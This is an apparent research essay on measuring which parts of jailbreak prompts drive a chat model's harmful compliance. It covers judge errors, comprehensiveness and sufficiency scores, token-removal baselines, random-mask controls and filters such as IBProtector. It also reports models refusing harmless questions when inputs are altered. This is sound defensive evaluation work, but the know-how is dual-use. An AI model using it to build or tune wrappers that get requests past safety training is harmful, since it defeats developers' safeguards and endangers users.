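More structured judges seem to do better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 replies. JADES, which splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores each one, agreed with people most often, at 92.3%. Its creators also built that dataset, which may have favoured it, but it also led on a second set of 330 replies without any refusals. On the second set, the JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate, but people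 agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it counted.

Even a careful judge needs a written rule for mixed answers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by usable harmful content as compliance. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts any reply containing an explicit refusal as a refusal, even if the model then delivers the content. The second rule makes sense for studying when models explicitly refuse, but it would miss some harmful compliance. An auditor should also give the judge the original request with every reply, because a judge that receives only the masked prompt may assess whether the model answered the fragments.

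### When the judge's errors depend on the mask

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, with the judge as an imperfect instrument. If p is the true compliance rate, a the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and b the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, then

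measured rate = a·p + b·(1 − p).

If a and b stay the same when the mask changes the prompt, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (a − b). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a true fall of 0.80 appears as 0.64. This error is tolerable because it can't produce a measured effect when the true effect is zero.

A judge whose errors change with the prompt is a worse problem. Suppose true compliance is 0.50 both before and after the marked tokens are removed, and the judge correctly flags 90% of harmful replies each time. Because of role-play in the full prompt, it also wrongly flags 20% of the harmless replies to that prompt, but none of those to the masked one. The measured rates are then 0.55 and 0.45, so a mask with no effect appears to lower compliance by ten percentage points.

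Such errors can run in either direction. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of the eight disagreements with a human were over replies that the judges labelled as refusals and the human labelled as compliance. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), all five disagreements were over replies that the judge labelled as compliance and the human labelled as refusals. In one control condition of that study, the judge's labels also gave a success rate of 32.3%, far higher than human raters found. The auditor therefore needs human labels for a sample of replies to every version of the prompt, not just the full prompts, from someone who doesn't know which version produced each reply.

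### Confused replies

Masked prompts often make little sense, and models respond to them with puzzled questions or nonsense. A keyword list that includes "sorry" counts "Sorry, could you clarify?" as a refusal but "Could you clarify?" as compliance. Both errors can make a mask look better than it is. The first makes it seem that removing the marked tokens stopped the model from complying, and the second makes it seem that the marked tokens alone were enough to make it comply.

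It is safer to use three labels. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) separates refused and complied from unclear, which covers empty, off-topic and garbled replies. (Its judge declined to label 34 of 800 replies, and a person had to label them.) Suppose the library assistant gives these replies to 100 copies of each prompt:

| Prompt | Names the murderer | Refuses | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85 | 15 | 0 |
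| Marked tokens removed | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Compliance falls by 45 points, while refusals rise by 15 and confused replies by 30. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates rates from coherent replies only, which here would give a fall from 85% to 57%, or 28 points. Leaving out confused replies could skew the result, because the prompts that still get coherent replies may be unusual. I would report the shares of compliant, refusing and confused replies, and count only the rise in refusals as restored refusal.

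### How many replies?

Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging prompts by a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of them. It recommends at least three replies per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions.

Those numbers are for sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, and estimating a compliance rate takes more replies. If 16 of 20 replies comply, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from 58% to 92%. If none of 20 comply, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 85% to 80%, an auditor needs about 900 replies to each version of the prompt.

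Sampling more replies to one prompt doesn't replace testing more prompts, because the claim concerns a whole set of jailbreaks. A bootstrap over prompts estimates how much the score varies with the choice of prompts. The program randomly draws a new set of prompts from the test set, the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Each time it draws a prompt, it must include all of that prompt's masked versions, so that the comparison is still between versions of the same prompt.

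Average success can also stay nearly the same while results for individual prompts change. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, average success on a single attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. Tests should therefore use the settings of the deployed system.

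Measurements should also use the deployed model. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to small models that an earlier project, DataDecide, had pretrained several times on the same data. When they compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs, the best of 91 attack wrappers was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs. A mask's scores on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

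### Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap

With an outcome settled, an auditor can calculate the two standard scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for classifiers. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its original label when it reads the full text x, and let r be the marked tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency gap = m(x) − m(r alone).

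Removing the tokens marked by a good mask should make the label much less likely (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should preserve the label (a low sufficiency gap). DeYoung and colleagues call the second score "sufficiency", which is confusing because a higher value is worse. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the marked tokens made the classifier's label more likely, which would be unexpected if those tokens were the reason for the label.

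Attribution methods give each token a score rather than producing a mask, so someone has to choose how many tokens to mark. DeYoung and colleagues rank the tokens, mark the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, and average the results. This stops a method from winning by a lucky choice of size or by marking the entire text, which would get perfect scores on both tests.

On film reviews, the averages were as follows. The second column measures agreement with the words that people marked as evidence.

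| Source of the token scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights agreed best with people (plausibility), but LIME scored better on both tests of the model (faithfulness). The random row is just as important, because the baseline varies between datasets. On another dataset, with texts of about 16 tokens, random scores had a sufficiency gap of 0.487. LIME had the best gap there, 0.389, which would have been worse than chance on film reviews.

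DeYoung and colleagues didn't apply these tests to systems that pass only the selected words to a classifier. They regard such systems as faithful by construction, since the classifier receives nothing else. The same argument applies to a filter like IBProtector, but only for the target model's reply to the masked prompt, because the model had received the whole prompt when it complied.

### Scores for generated answers

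A chatbot's answer has no single label whose probability an auditor can look up. The simplest adaptation replaces m with v, the share of sampled replies that the judge counts as harmful compliance. If N is the full prompt and M the marked part,

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without M),

sufficiency gap = v(N) − v(M).

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, choose a sentence from the model's original answer and measure how much of it is preserved when the model answers an altered prompt. They call this amount "sufficiency" when the prompt keeps only the marked sentences, and "comprehensiveness" when those sentences are removed. Lower comprehensiveness is therefore better in their paper, whereas higher is better in ERASER.

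They also subtract one from the other to get a "faithfulness gap". If survival means harmful compliance, this equals v(M) − v(N without M), or ERASER's comprehensiveness minus the sufficiency gap. The single number loses information, because a gap of 0.1 could come from 90% compliance with the marked part alone and 80% with the rest of the prompt, or from 10% and 0%.

Rezaee and colleagues used biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts, and measured in three ways how well a sentence survives when the prompt is altered. The first uses a separate model to check whether the new text implies the original sentence. The second finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. The third calculates how probable the original wording is under the altered prompt. The first two depend on newly generated text, so the researchers averaged each over three random seeds.

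| How they chose the prompt sentences | Gap by implication | Gap by similar meaning | Gap by probability of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Matching words between prompt and answer | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Plain word matching does worse than the interpreter on one measure and much better on the other two. The masks are the same in each column, so the whole difference comes from which outcome is measured. Random selection does badly on all three, which suggests that each measures something real.

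None of them measures harmful compliance, though. If the altered prompt makes the library assistant name the murderer in different words, the original sentence may not appear in the new reply even though the assistant complied just as fully. A refusal could also contain a harmless sentence about gossip from the original reply. For jailbreaks, the judge's verdict on the whole reply is the better outcome measure, even though the judge makes errors.

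### A nearly perfect mask that misses a driver

Both scores can look excellent for a mask that leaves out half of what makes the model comply. Take an invented prompt with a request R and two wrapper sentences, W1 and W2. Suppose that we know the compliance rates exactly:

| Parts the model receives | Compliance |
|---|---|
| R | 0.05 |
| R and W1 | 0.80 |
| R and W2 | 0.80 |
| R, W1 and W2 | 0.85 |
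| Anything without R | 0 |

Either wrapper sentence is almost enough to get an answer. These are the scores of five possible masks:

| Marked parts | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| R and W1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| W1 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| W1 and W2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| R, W1 and W2 | 0.85 | 0 |

The mask {R, W1} scores close to perfect, yet it omits W2, which is exactly as effective as W1. Its comprehensiveness is high only because removing the mask removes the request, which leaves the model nothing to comply with. For the same reason, {R} alone has the highest possible comprehensiveness. The mask {W1, W2} contains exactly the drivers of compliance, but it has the worst possible sufficiency gap because the wrapper by itself asks for nothing harmful.

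Averaging over mask sizes makes this worse. Over masks of one, two and three parts, a method that ranks the request R first, followed by the wrapper sentences W1 and W2, averages 0.85 for comprehensiveness and 0.28 for the sufficiency gap. A method that ranks both wrapper sentences above the request averages 0.57 on each. A method therefore gets better standard scores by ranking the request first, even though the model refuses the request 95% of the time when it stands alone.

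The remedy is to keep R in every version of the prompt and let the mask cover only the wrapper:

| Marked wrapper parts, with R always present | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 |
| W1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| W1 and W2 | 0.80 | 0 |

The mask {W1} has a comprehensiveness of only 0.05 out of a possible 0.80, because the model still complies 80% of the time without W1. This low score shows that the mask omits something. An auditor still needs both scores, because if the model complied only when both wrapper sentences were present, {W1} would have the full comprehensiveness of 0.80, and only its sufficiency gap, also 0.80, would show the omission.

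Removing both wrapper sentences together reduces compliance from 0.85 to 0.05, but deleting one part at a time from the full prompt gives scores of 0.85 for R and only 0.05 for each wrapper sentence. With 20 replies per version, 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero, so the auditor would probably conclude from these scores that the wrapper is irrelevant. Single deletions can miss every part of a wrapper that drives compliance, and the risk grows as attackers add more redundant text.

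The wrapper does get credit under Shapley values. With all three parts as players, R gets 0.567 and each wrapper sentence gets 0.142. The three values sum to 0.85, up to rounding. If R is always included, W1 raises compliance by 0.75 when added before W2 and by 0.05 when added after it. Its Shapley value is then the average, 0.40, and W2's is the same.

These equal shares don't show whether the two sentences are redundant or work only together, but deleting W1 from the full prompt does. Here the deletion lowers compliance by 0.05, whereas it would lower it by 0.80 if the model needed both sentences.

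## Choosing how to remove tokens and which controls to run

Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap both compare a full prompt with an altered one, so both depend on what the auditor puts in place of the removed tokens. If compliance falls, the removed tokens may have been driving it. The model may also be reacting to an out-of-distribution input, which is one unlike those in its training data, such as a sentence with half its words replaced by full stops. That reaction can obscure the effect the auditor wants to measure.

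### Lost information or a strange input?

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this reaction can be in an image classifier. Their classifier labelled 76.7% of ordinary photos correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photo's pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new classifiers trained on the damaged photos reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there and the original classifier couldn't use it.

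Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to the usual way of stating the problem. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing part of the input clearly caused the drop, and that asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model. They worry instead that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect, such as the model's random initialization. They imagine a classifier that learns to rate single words as positive or negative. If a researcher measures each word's importance by replacing it with a special mask token, every score depends on the classifier's output for that token. The token never appeared in the training data, so the data did not determine that output.

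Both points matter for jailbreaks. "Replacing these tokens with full stops prevents the model from complying" can be a true causal claim even if the effect comes entirely from adding the full stops rather than removing the tokens. But a developer wants to know which words got the request past the safety training, and this claim doesn't establish that.

Refusal makes the problem worse for chat models, because confused replies and refusals of strange text both lower compliance. By contrast, a film-review classifier given nonsense must still choose between positive and negative, and its errors may go either way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that altering an input can itself cause refusal, especially when the change makes the text less natural. Masking the content creator's question had this effect on LLaMA-2.

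A mask over 30% of a prompt needs a different baseline from a mask over 5%, because the rejection rate can depend heavily on how much of the prompt is altered. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) tested SmoothLLM's random character changes on prompts from the GCG attack. The rejection rate rose from 4% with 5% of the characters altered to 76% with 30% altered. For readable prompts from the PAIR attack, it never exceeded 24%. A rejection might be a sound refusal of a harmful request or a reaction to misspelt text, and these rates don't distinguish between the two.

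Models also differ in how they react to altered inputs. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested small changes to the images and text given to vision-language models, most of which raised refusal rates by 5 to 12 points. Adding background noise raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%, while rates in the GPT-5 and Gemini families varied by less than 5 points on average. *RefusalBench* (2025) found that refusals rose steadily as source passages were altered more heavily, although refusing is often right when a passage no longer supports an answer. An auditor therefore has to measure the reaction in the target model.

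### One filter, five replacement tokens

IBProtector normally replaces the tokens it removes with full stops. Liu and colleagues also tried exclamation marks, spaces, random tokens and the unknown-word token. The table gives the share of PAIR attacks that succeeded and the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered with each replacement.

| Replacement | Vicuna, attacks | Vicuna, quiz | LLaMA-2, attacks | LLaMA-2, quiz |
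|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87.5% | 97.8% | 67.5% | 98.7% |
| Full stop | 19.2% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 97.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 16.7% | 96.1% | 10.8% | 95.7% |
| Unknown-word token | 12.5% | 92.6% | 8.3% | 92.2% |
| Space | 5.8% | 92.6% | 28.3% | 97.8% |
| Random token | 2.5% | 89.6% | 1.7% | 67.4% |

Replacing the dropped tokens with spaces instead of full stops makes the filter more effective on Vicuna and less effective on LLaMA-2. Based on these figures, the estimated contribution of the dropped tokens to LLaMA-2's compliance would be 51 points with full stops, 39 with spaces and 66 with random tokens. Some of the variation may come from the masks, since IBProtector draws them partly at random.

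The quiz results show how much refusal unusual input alone can cause. LLaMA-2 answered 98.7% of the harmless quiz questions without the filter, but only 67.4% when the filter used random tokens. Liu and colleagues count a question as answered unless the reply contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so the filter led to such replies on about three in ten more questions. They suggest that the random tokens made the input out-of-distribution. The same reaction presumably contributed to the very low attack success rate of 1.7%.

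Full stops did much less harm. In one published example, the filter replaced many of the words in a question about a fried cornmeal food with full stops, and the model still correctly answered "hush puppies". But this is a favourable test, because the extractor's training rewarded it for keeping quiz questions answerable. It doesn't show how the model would respond to full stops within a role-play.

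Scoring by keywords may also exaggerate or hide the differences. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of LLaMA-2's replies to the same PAIR prompts from 1 to 5. The average was 1.37 with random tokens, 1.16 with spaces and 1.13 with full stops. Random tokens thus looked safest of the five by keywords but most harmful by GPT-4's rating, though all the averages are close to the minimum. The apparent rise to 28.3% with spaces may be mostly harmless replies that contained no refusal phrase.

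Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the choice of replacement has no significant effect on the defence. They ranked the five replacements on each measure and used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.54).

Their statistic of 3.09 matches a calculation that pools 14 rankings: six safety measures and the quiz score, for each of the two models. Random tokens rank first on PAIR success and last on the quiz for both models, so these ranks cancel out when pooled. Ranks also don't reflect the size of a difference, so random tokens would still have come last if LLaMA-2 had answered 92.0% of the quiz with them instead of 67.4%. The 14 rankings aren't independent either, since several measures score the same replies.

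A test this small could easily miss a real difference in overall quality, and it was not suited to showing that the replacements affect compliance equally. The individual figures strongly suggest that they don't. On LLaMA-2, the percentages correspond to 34 successful attacks out of 120 with spaces and 2 out of 120 with random tokens. If the choice between them made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. Full stops may still be a sensible default for a filter, because they kept the average quiz score highest.

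### Random defences are not random masks

Liu and colleagues also compared IBProtector with two defences that randomly choose what to alter. The percentages are again the success rates of PAIR attacks.

| Defence | What it does to the prompt | Vicuna | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| SmoothLLM | Alters random characters | 68.3% | 43.3% |
| RA-LLM | Deletes random tokens | 34.2% | 40.0% |
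| IBProtector | Replaces tokens chosen by its extractor with full stops | 19.2% | 16.7% |

The learned choice of tokens may not explain the whole gap between the last row and the two above it, because the defences also differ in the unit they alter, what they leave behind and how much of the prompt they change. *SmoothLLM* (2023) alters a set percentage of characters, and one altered character can split a familiar word into several odd fragments. RA-LLM joins the remaining text after each deletion, while IBProtector puts a full stop where the deleted text was.

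Matching the share of tokens removed is difficult. IBProtector's default setting aims to keep about half of the tokens, yet Liu and colleagues found that its masked prompts were about as similar to the originals as prompts with a random 10% of tokens masked. The share it removes also varies from prompt to prompt.

On Vicuna, the two random defences differ by 34 points, although neither selects tokens for their content. RA-LLM and IBProtector differ by only 15. How a defence damages a prompt therefore seems to matter at least as much as where it does so. The comparison is still useful for choosing a defence, and Liu and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on one copy of each prompt to keep it fair. Testing whether the mask explains the model's compliance would mean moving IBProtector's full stops to random places and leaving everything else unchanged. Liu and colleagues didn't run this test, though it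 would take very little work.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they did the following:

1. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. They replaced the highest-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with an average colour.
3. They trained five new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images.
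4. They measured accuracy on the altered test images.

If accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, the method has probably found informative pixels, because the new classifiers were trained on images with blank areas. A test on a small artificial dataset shows why retraining helps. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information, and the researchers used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until they had removed all 12 useless features.

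On real photos, three common gradient-based methods seemed to work without retraining. After retraining, they did no better than random rankings and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates clearly beat random rankings, so the test can also detect a good ranking.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five classifiers on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. They also acknowledge that the retrained classifiers aren't the model that produced the explanation. This problem is especially serious for jailbreaks, because a chat model retrained on masked prompts might refuse for new reasons, and its behaviour wouldn't show why the deployed model complied.

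### Training on masked inputs from the start

Hase and colleagues avoid the second objection by training the model on masked text before they explain its predictions. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. They then use the same model for the task and the tests. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points.

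This training changed the scores considerably. On BoolQ, a reading-comprehension dataset, the researchers tried many random sets of words and kept the best-scoring ones. Comprehensiveness averaged 55.8 points on ordinary models and 31.6 on models trained with masked text. Much of the higher figure apparently came from the ordinary models' reaction to unfamiliar text.

Searching for a good mask can make the problem worse because, as Hase and colleagues explain, it is easier to find words that push confidence to an extreme when the inputs are out-of-distribution. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the best random sets of words had an average sufficiency gap of −1.5 points on ordinary models, meaning that a few words made the models slightly more confident than the full text did. The gap was 15.4 points on models trained on masked text. IBProtector's extractor learned from the target model's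 response to full stops, so its masks could exploit that response in the same way. Testing the masks with a different replacement is therefore particularly informative.

For models without this training, Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove tokens. They removed the same random tokens each time and treated the model's accuracy as a sign of how familiar the resulting input was to it. Using a special mask token and blocking attention to the removed positions worked best. Deleting tokens and zeroing their embeddings often did worse. Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses regularly scored more than 10 points below the best method. That gap may be weak evidence that the filled-in text was unfamiliar, because a plausible but wrong word can change what a sentence means.

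Later work suggests that masked training need not make a model much worse. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned the RoBERTa model this way without losing performance on any of 16 datasets. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues also trained on masked text, scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models on benchmarks, even though those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But someone has to plan such training before the audit, and Steerling-8B needed 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining. *F-Fidelity* (2024) is an evaluation designed to withstand shifts in the input, but it too requires fine-tuning and access to the model's weights.

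Training on masked text is also a problem for jailbreaks because it would change the behaviour being tested. Hase and colleagues give each masked copy the label of the original text. For a successful jailbreak, the equivalent label is harmful compliance, so their method would train the model to give dangerous answers to fragments of attack prompts. Labelling the fragments with refusals would instead train the model to refuse whenever it receives masked text.

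### Removing equal amounts

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, deal with a narrower problem, which is that two explanations may remove different amounts of the prompt. They start from soft perturbation, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. The effect is the Hellinger distance between the next-token probabilities before (p) and after (p′) the change:

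H = (1/√2) · √[Σ (√pⱼ − √p′ⱼ)²].

The distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Let Δ_keep be the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, Δ_drop the distance when they tend to go, and Δ₀ the distance when every embedding is zero. The two existing scores are

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀,

Soft-NC = Δ_drop / Δ₀.

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

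These metrics favour methods that give every token a high number. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while a gradient-based method called DeepLIFT kept 20. Random scores also had a better Soft-NS (0.132 compared with 0.087), even though they contained no information about the model.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share π:

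(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens. Take four tokens with scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04. For π = 0.5, the right power is 0.5, which turns the scores into 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The order stays the same, and any other method set to π = 0.5 will also keep half the tokens on average. π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC are the old scores calculated with these adjusted numbers. Huang and Chan vary π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

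Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods on a Llama and a Mistral model, averaging over five datasets. All eight beat random scores on π-Soft-NS. On π-Soft-NC, random scores beat three of the methods on one model and two on the other. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, scored highest on π-Soft-NC for both models, but its lead over random was large on one (0.919 to 0.779) and small on the other (0.520 to 0.499).

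The advantage over random scores appeared only at shares above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more of the surrounding text or the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. Either way, these results offer little support for the claim that a mask isolates a few decisive tokens.

Masks that retain the same share of a prompt can still produce unnatural inputs, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. Some of their π-Soft-NC averages exceed 1, with the highest at 2.4, which means that removing part of the prompt moved the predictions further than blanking all of it. Loss of information alone would hardly explain that. An auditor could easily adopt the practice of comparing masks only at the same retained share, but would have to replace the metric, which compares next-token probabilities, with a measure of harmful compliance.

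### Several removal methods and many random masks

ICE, which stands for "intervention-consistent explanation", needs no training. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, take the top 20% of tokens according to an attribution method and measure how much of the prediction survives when only those tokens remain:

NSR = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)] / [s(full text) − s(empty input)],

where s is the model's score for its original prediction and NSR stands for normalised score retention. They repeat the measurement for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance level. The p-value is

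p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1).

With 50 random sets, it can't be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02.

Basu and Chakraborty do this with two removal methods. Deletion closes the gaps, while retrieval infill fills them with stretches of text from other examples, leaving out words that indicate a label. Marked and random tokens go through the same procedure, so much of the effect of the altered text's strangeness should cancel out. Some may remain, because removing some sets of tokens leaves more readable text than removing others.

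They tested seven models on four English tasks, with 500 examples for each. These are three of the win rates for attention scores:

| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the same explanation looks excellent under deletion and slightly worse than chance under infill. This 44-point gap was the largest, and the median gap on short texts was only 1.7 points. On long reviews, infill usually gave the higher figure, so an auditor can't assume that either method is always more cautious. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and treating close agreement, as with Qwen, as stronger evidence.

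They also describe 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method as worse than random under deletion. This is a little harsh, because 16 of the 18 have win rates between 40% and 50%. It would be fairer to call most of them no better than random, which is still a poor result for an explanation.

Special mask tokens failed badly on GPT-2. The win rate for attention scores was 59.8% with deletion but about 13% with two kinds of mask token. A removal method that suits one type of model may therefore give meaningless results on another.

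Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, give a further reason to include random masks. They tested text classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of review and found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores often improved, and that the scores of random explanations often improved too. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on grocery reviews, random explanations scored 0.27 on comprehensiveness, while attention weights scored 0.22. Many jailbreak prompts are unusual even before masking, so a raw score may be inflated.

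| Remedy | Access needed | Main cost | Use on a deployed chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining after removal | Training data and the whole training process | New models for every mask | Impractical, and it tests a different model |
| Training on masked inputs | Weights and a training process | At least one extra training run | Only for the developer, and it may change when the model refuses |
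| π-Soft scores | Embeddings and output probabilities | 15 random samples at each of 19 shares | Possible for models with public weights |
| Random masks with several removal methods | Replies only | 50 or more masks per prompt | Feasible |

For a chatbot, the last option can require many replies. With 100 prompts, 50 random masks, two removal methods and 20 replies for each combination, the total is 200,000 replies. An auditor who needs only the average effect of random masks can take one reply per combination, which reduces the total to 10,000.

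### A set of controls

Suppose three filters each mark part of the wrapper in a set of jailbreak prompts. Replacing the marked tokens with full stops lowers compliance from 85% to 20% in all three cases. These invented results show how the controls can separate them:

| Test | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the full prompt | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Compliance, marked tokens replaced with full stops | 20% | 20% | 20% |
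| Compliance, random masks of the same size and shape | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| Harmless requests answered, same marked tokens replaced | 97% | 95% | 30% |
| Compliance, marked tokens deleted | 25% | 70% | 75% |
| Compliance, marked part rewritten fluently | 25% | 80% | 80% |

**Random masks of equal size and span shape.** If the filter's mask covers runs of six, three and one tokens, each random mask should cover runs of the same lengths elsewhere in the wrapper, leaving the request and template tokens unchanged. Shape matters because ten scattered full stops can spoil ten phrases, while a block of ten may remove one sentence and leave the others readable. Mask A lowers compliance by 65 points and its random counterparts lower it by 10, so the choice of tokens matters. Mask B lowers compliance barely more than random masks do, which means that damage almost anywhere in the wrapper has the same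 effect. If random masks lowered compliance more than the filter's mask did, the filter would be marking the less important parts. When a mask covers most of the wrapper, random masks overlap with it heavily, so a small difference is uninformative.

**The same masks on harmless prompts.** The auditor keeps the wrapper, swaps the harmful request for a harmless one and replaces the same tokens. In the book-club prompt, "Who wrote the novel?" can stand in for the question about the murderer. With mask C, the model answers only 30% of harmless requests, so the mask's effect on attacks could come from confusing the model. Masks A and B pass this test, but passing isn't conclusive, because a model might tolerate odd punctuation around a harmless question and still become more cautious when the question is harmful. Failing is more informative, because random damage to a harmless prompt doesn't necessarily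 stop the model from answering it. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023), which introduced RA-LLM, reports that random deletion reduced one model's rate of answering harmless prompts only from 95.3% to 92.0%.

Full stops, deletion and neutral text from other prompts make a reasonable minimum set of replacements. Mask A has much the same effect under full stops and deletion. Masks B and C work with full stops but have little effect when the auditor deletes the tokens, so the full stops are probably responsible. If the results differ less sharply, the auditor should report the range rather than the most favourable figure. Neutral text also needs checking, because a sentence from another jailbreak prompt could introduce a new driver of compliance.

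**A fluent rewrite changes only the marked part of the prompt.** If a mask covers "Reply with the librarian's next line", the auditor might replace it with "Reply in no more than two sentences" and leave every other word alone. The new prompt reads normally, so strange input is unlikely to explain a fall in compliance. Mask A passes this test, but the rewrites for B and C leave compliance almost unchanged. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) supports this kind of test for ready-made chat models. In its experiments, different programs for writing fluent replacements gave consistent results, while other ways of replacing tokens did not.

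Each prompt needs more than one rewrite, because refusals can be unstable. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) found that Llama often refused a prompt but accepted a close paraphrase of it, while the Qwen models were the most stable. The auditor should therefore also paraphrase the marked part without changing its meaning, and rewrite unmarked parts of similar length. If compliance falls only when the meaning of the marked part changes, that meaning is a good candidate for a driver of compliance. If faithful paraphrases stop compliance too, the exact wording may matter, or the model may be so close to refusing that almost any edit makes it refuse. Rewriting the unmarked parts helps to distinguish these explanations, since only a model close to refusing should refuse after those edits as well.

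Garbled attack strings have no fluent paraphrase. Replacing the whole string with an ordinary sentence can show that the string matters, but not which fragments matter. If a mask marks only some fragments, the auditor has to compare it with random masks within the string and check whether different replacements give similar results.

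## Testing whether the mask encodes the verdict

A filter can do well on removal tests even if the tokens in its mask aren't evidence of anything. The extractor processes the whole prompt before selecting tokens, so it can first classify the prompt as an attack and then encode that verdict in its selection. This is leakage, meaning that the pattern of the mask carries information about the verdict beyond what the kept tokens contain.

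Suppose every prompt in a training set begins with "Please" and ends with a question mark, and half of the prompts are attacks. A researcher trains an extractor that may keep only one token of each prompt, together with a classifier that labels the prompt from that token. The extractor learns to keep "Please" in attacks and the question mark in harmless prompts, and the classifier learns this code, so together they label every prompt correctly. Someone who treated the mask as an explanation would conclude that "Please" is the sign of an attack, although it appears in every prompt.

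### How joint training produces a code

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed the same thing with images of handwritten digits. They used L2X, an existing method that trains an extractor and a classifier together, and let the extractor keep only one of each image's 784 pixels. The classifier still identified 96.0% of the digits. The value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well, so the classifier must have used the pixel's position.

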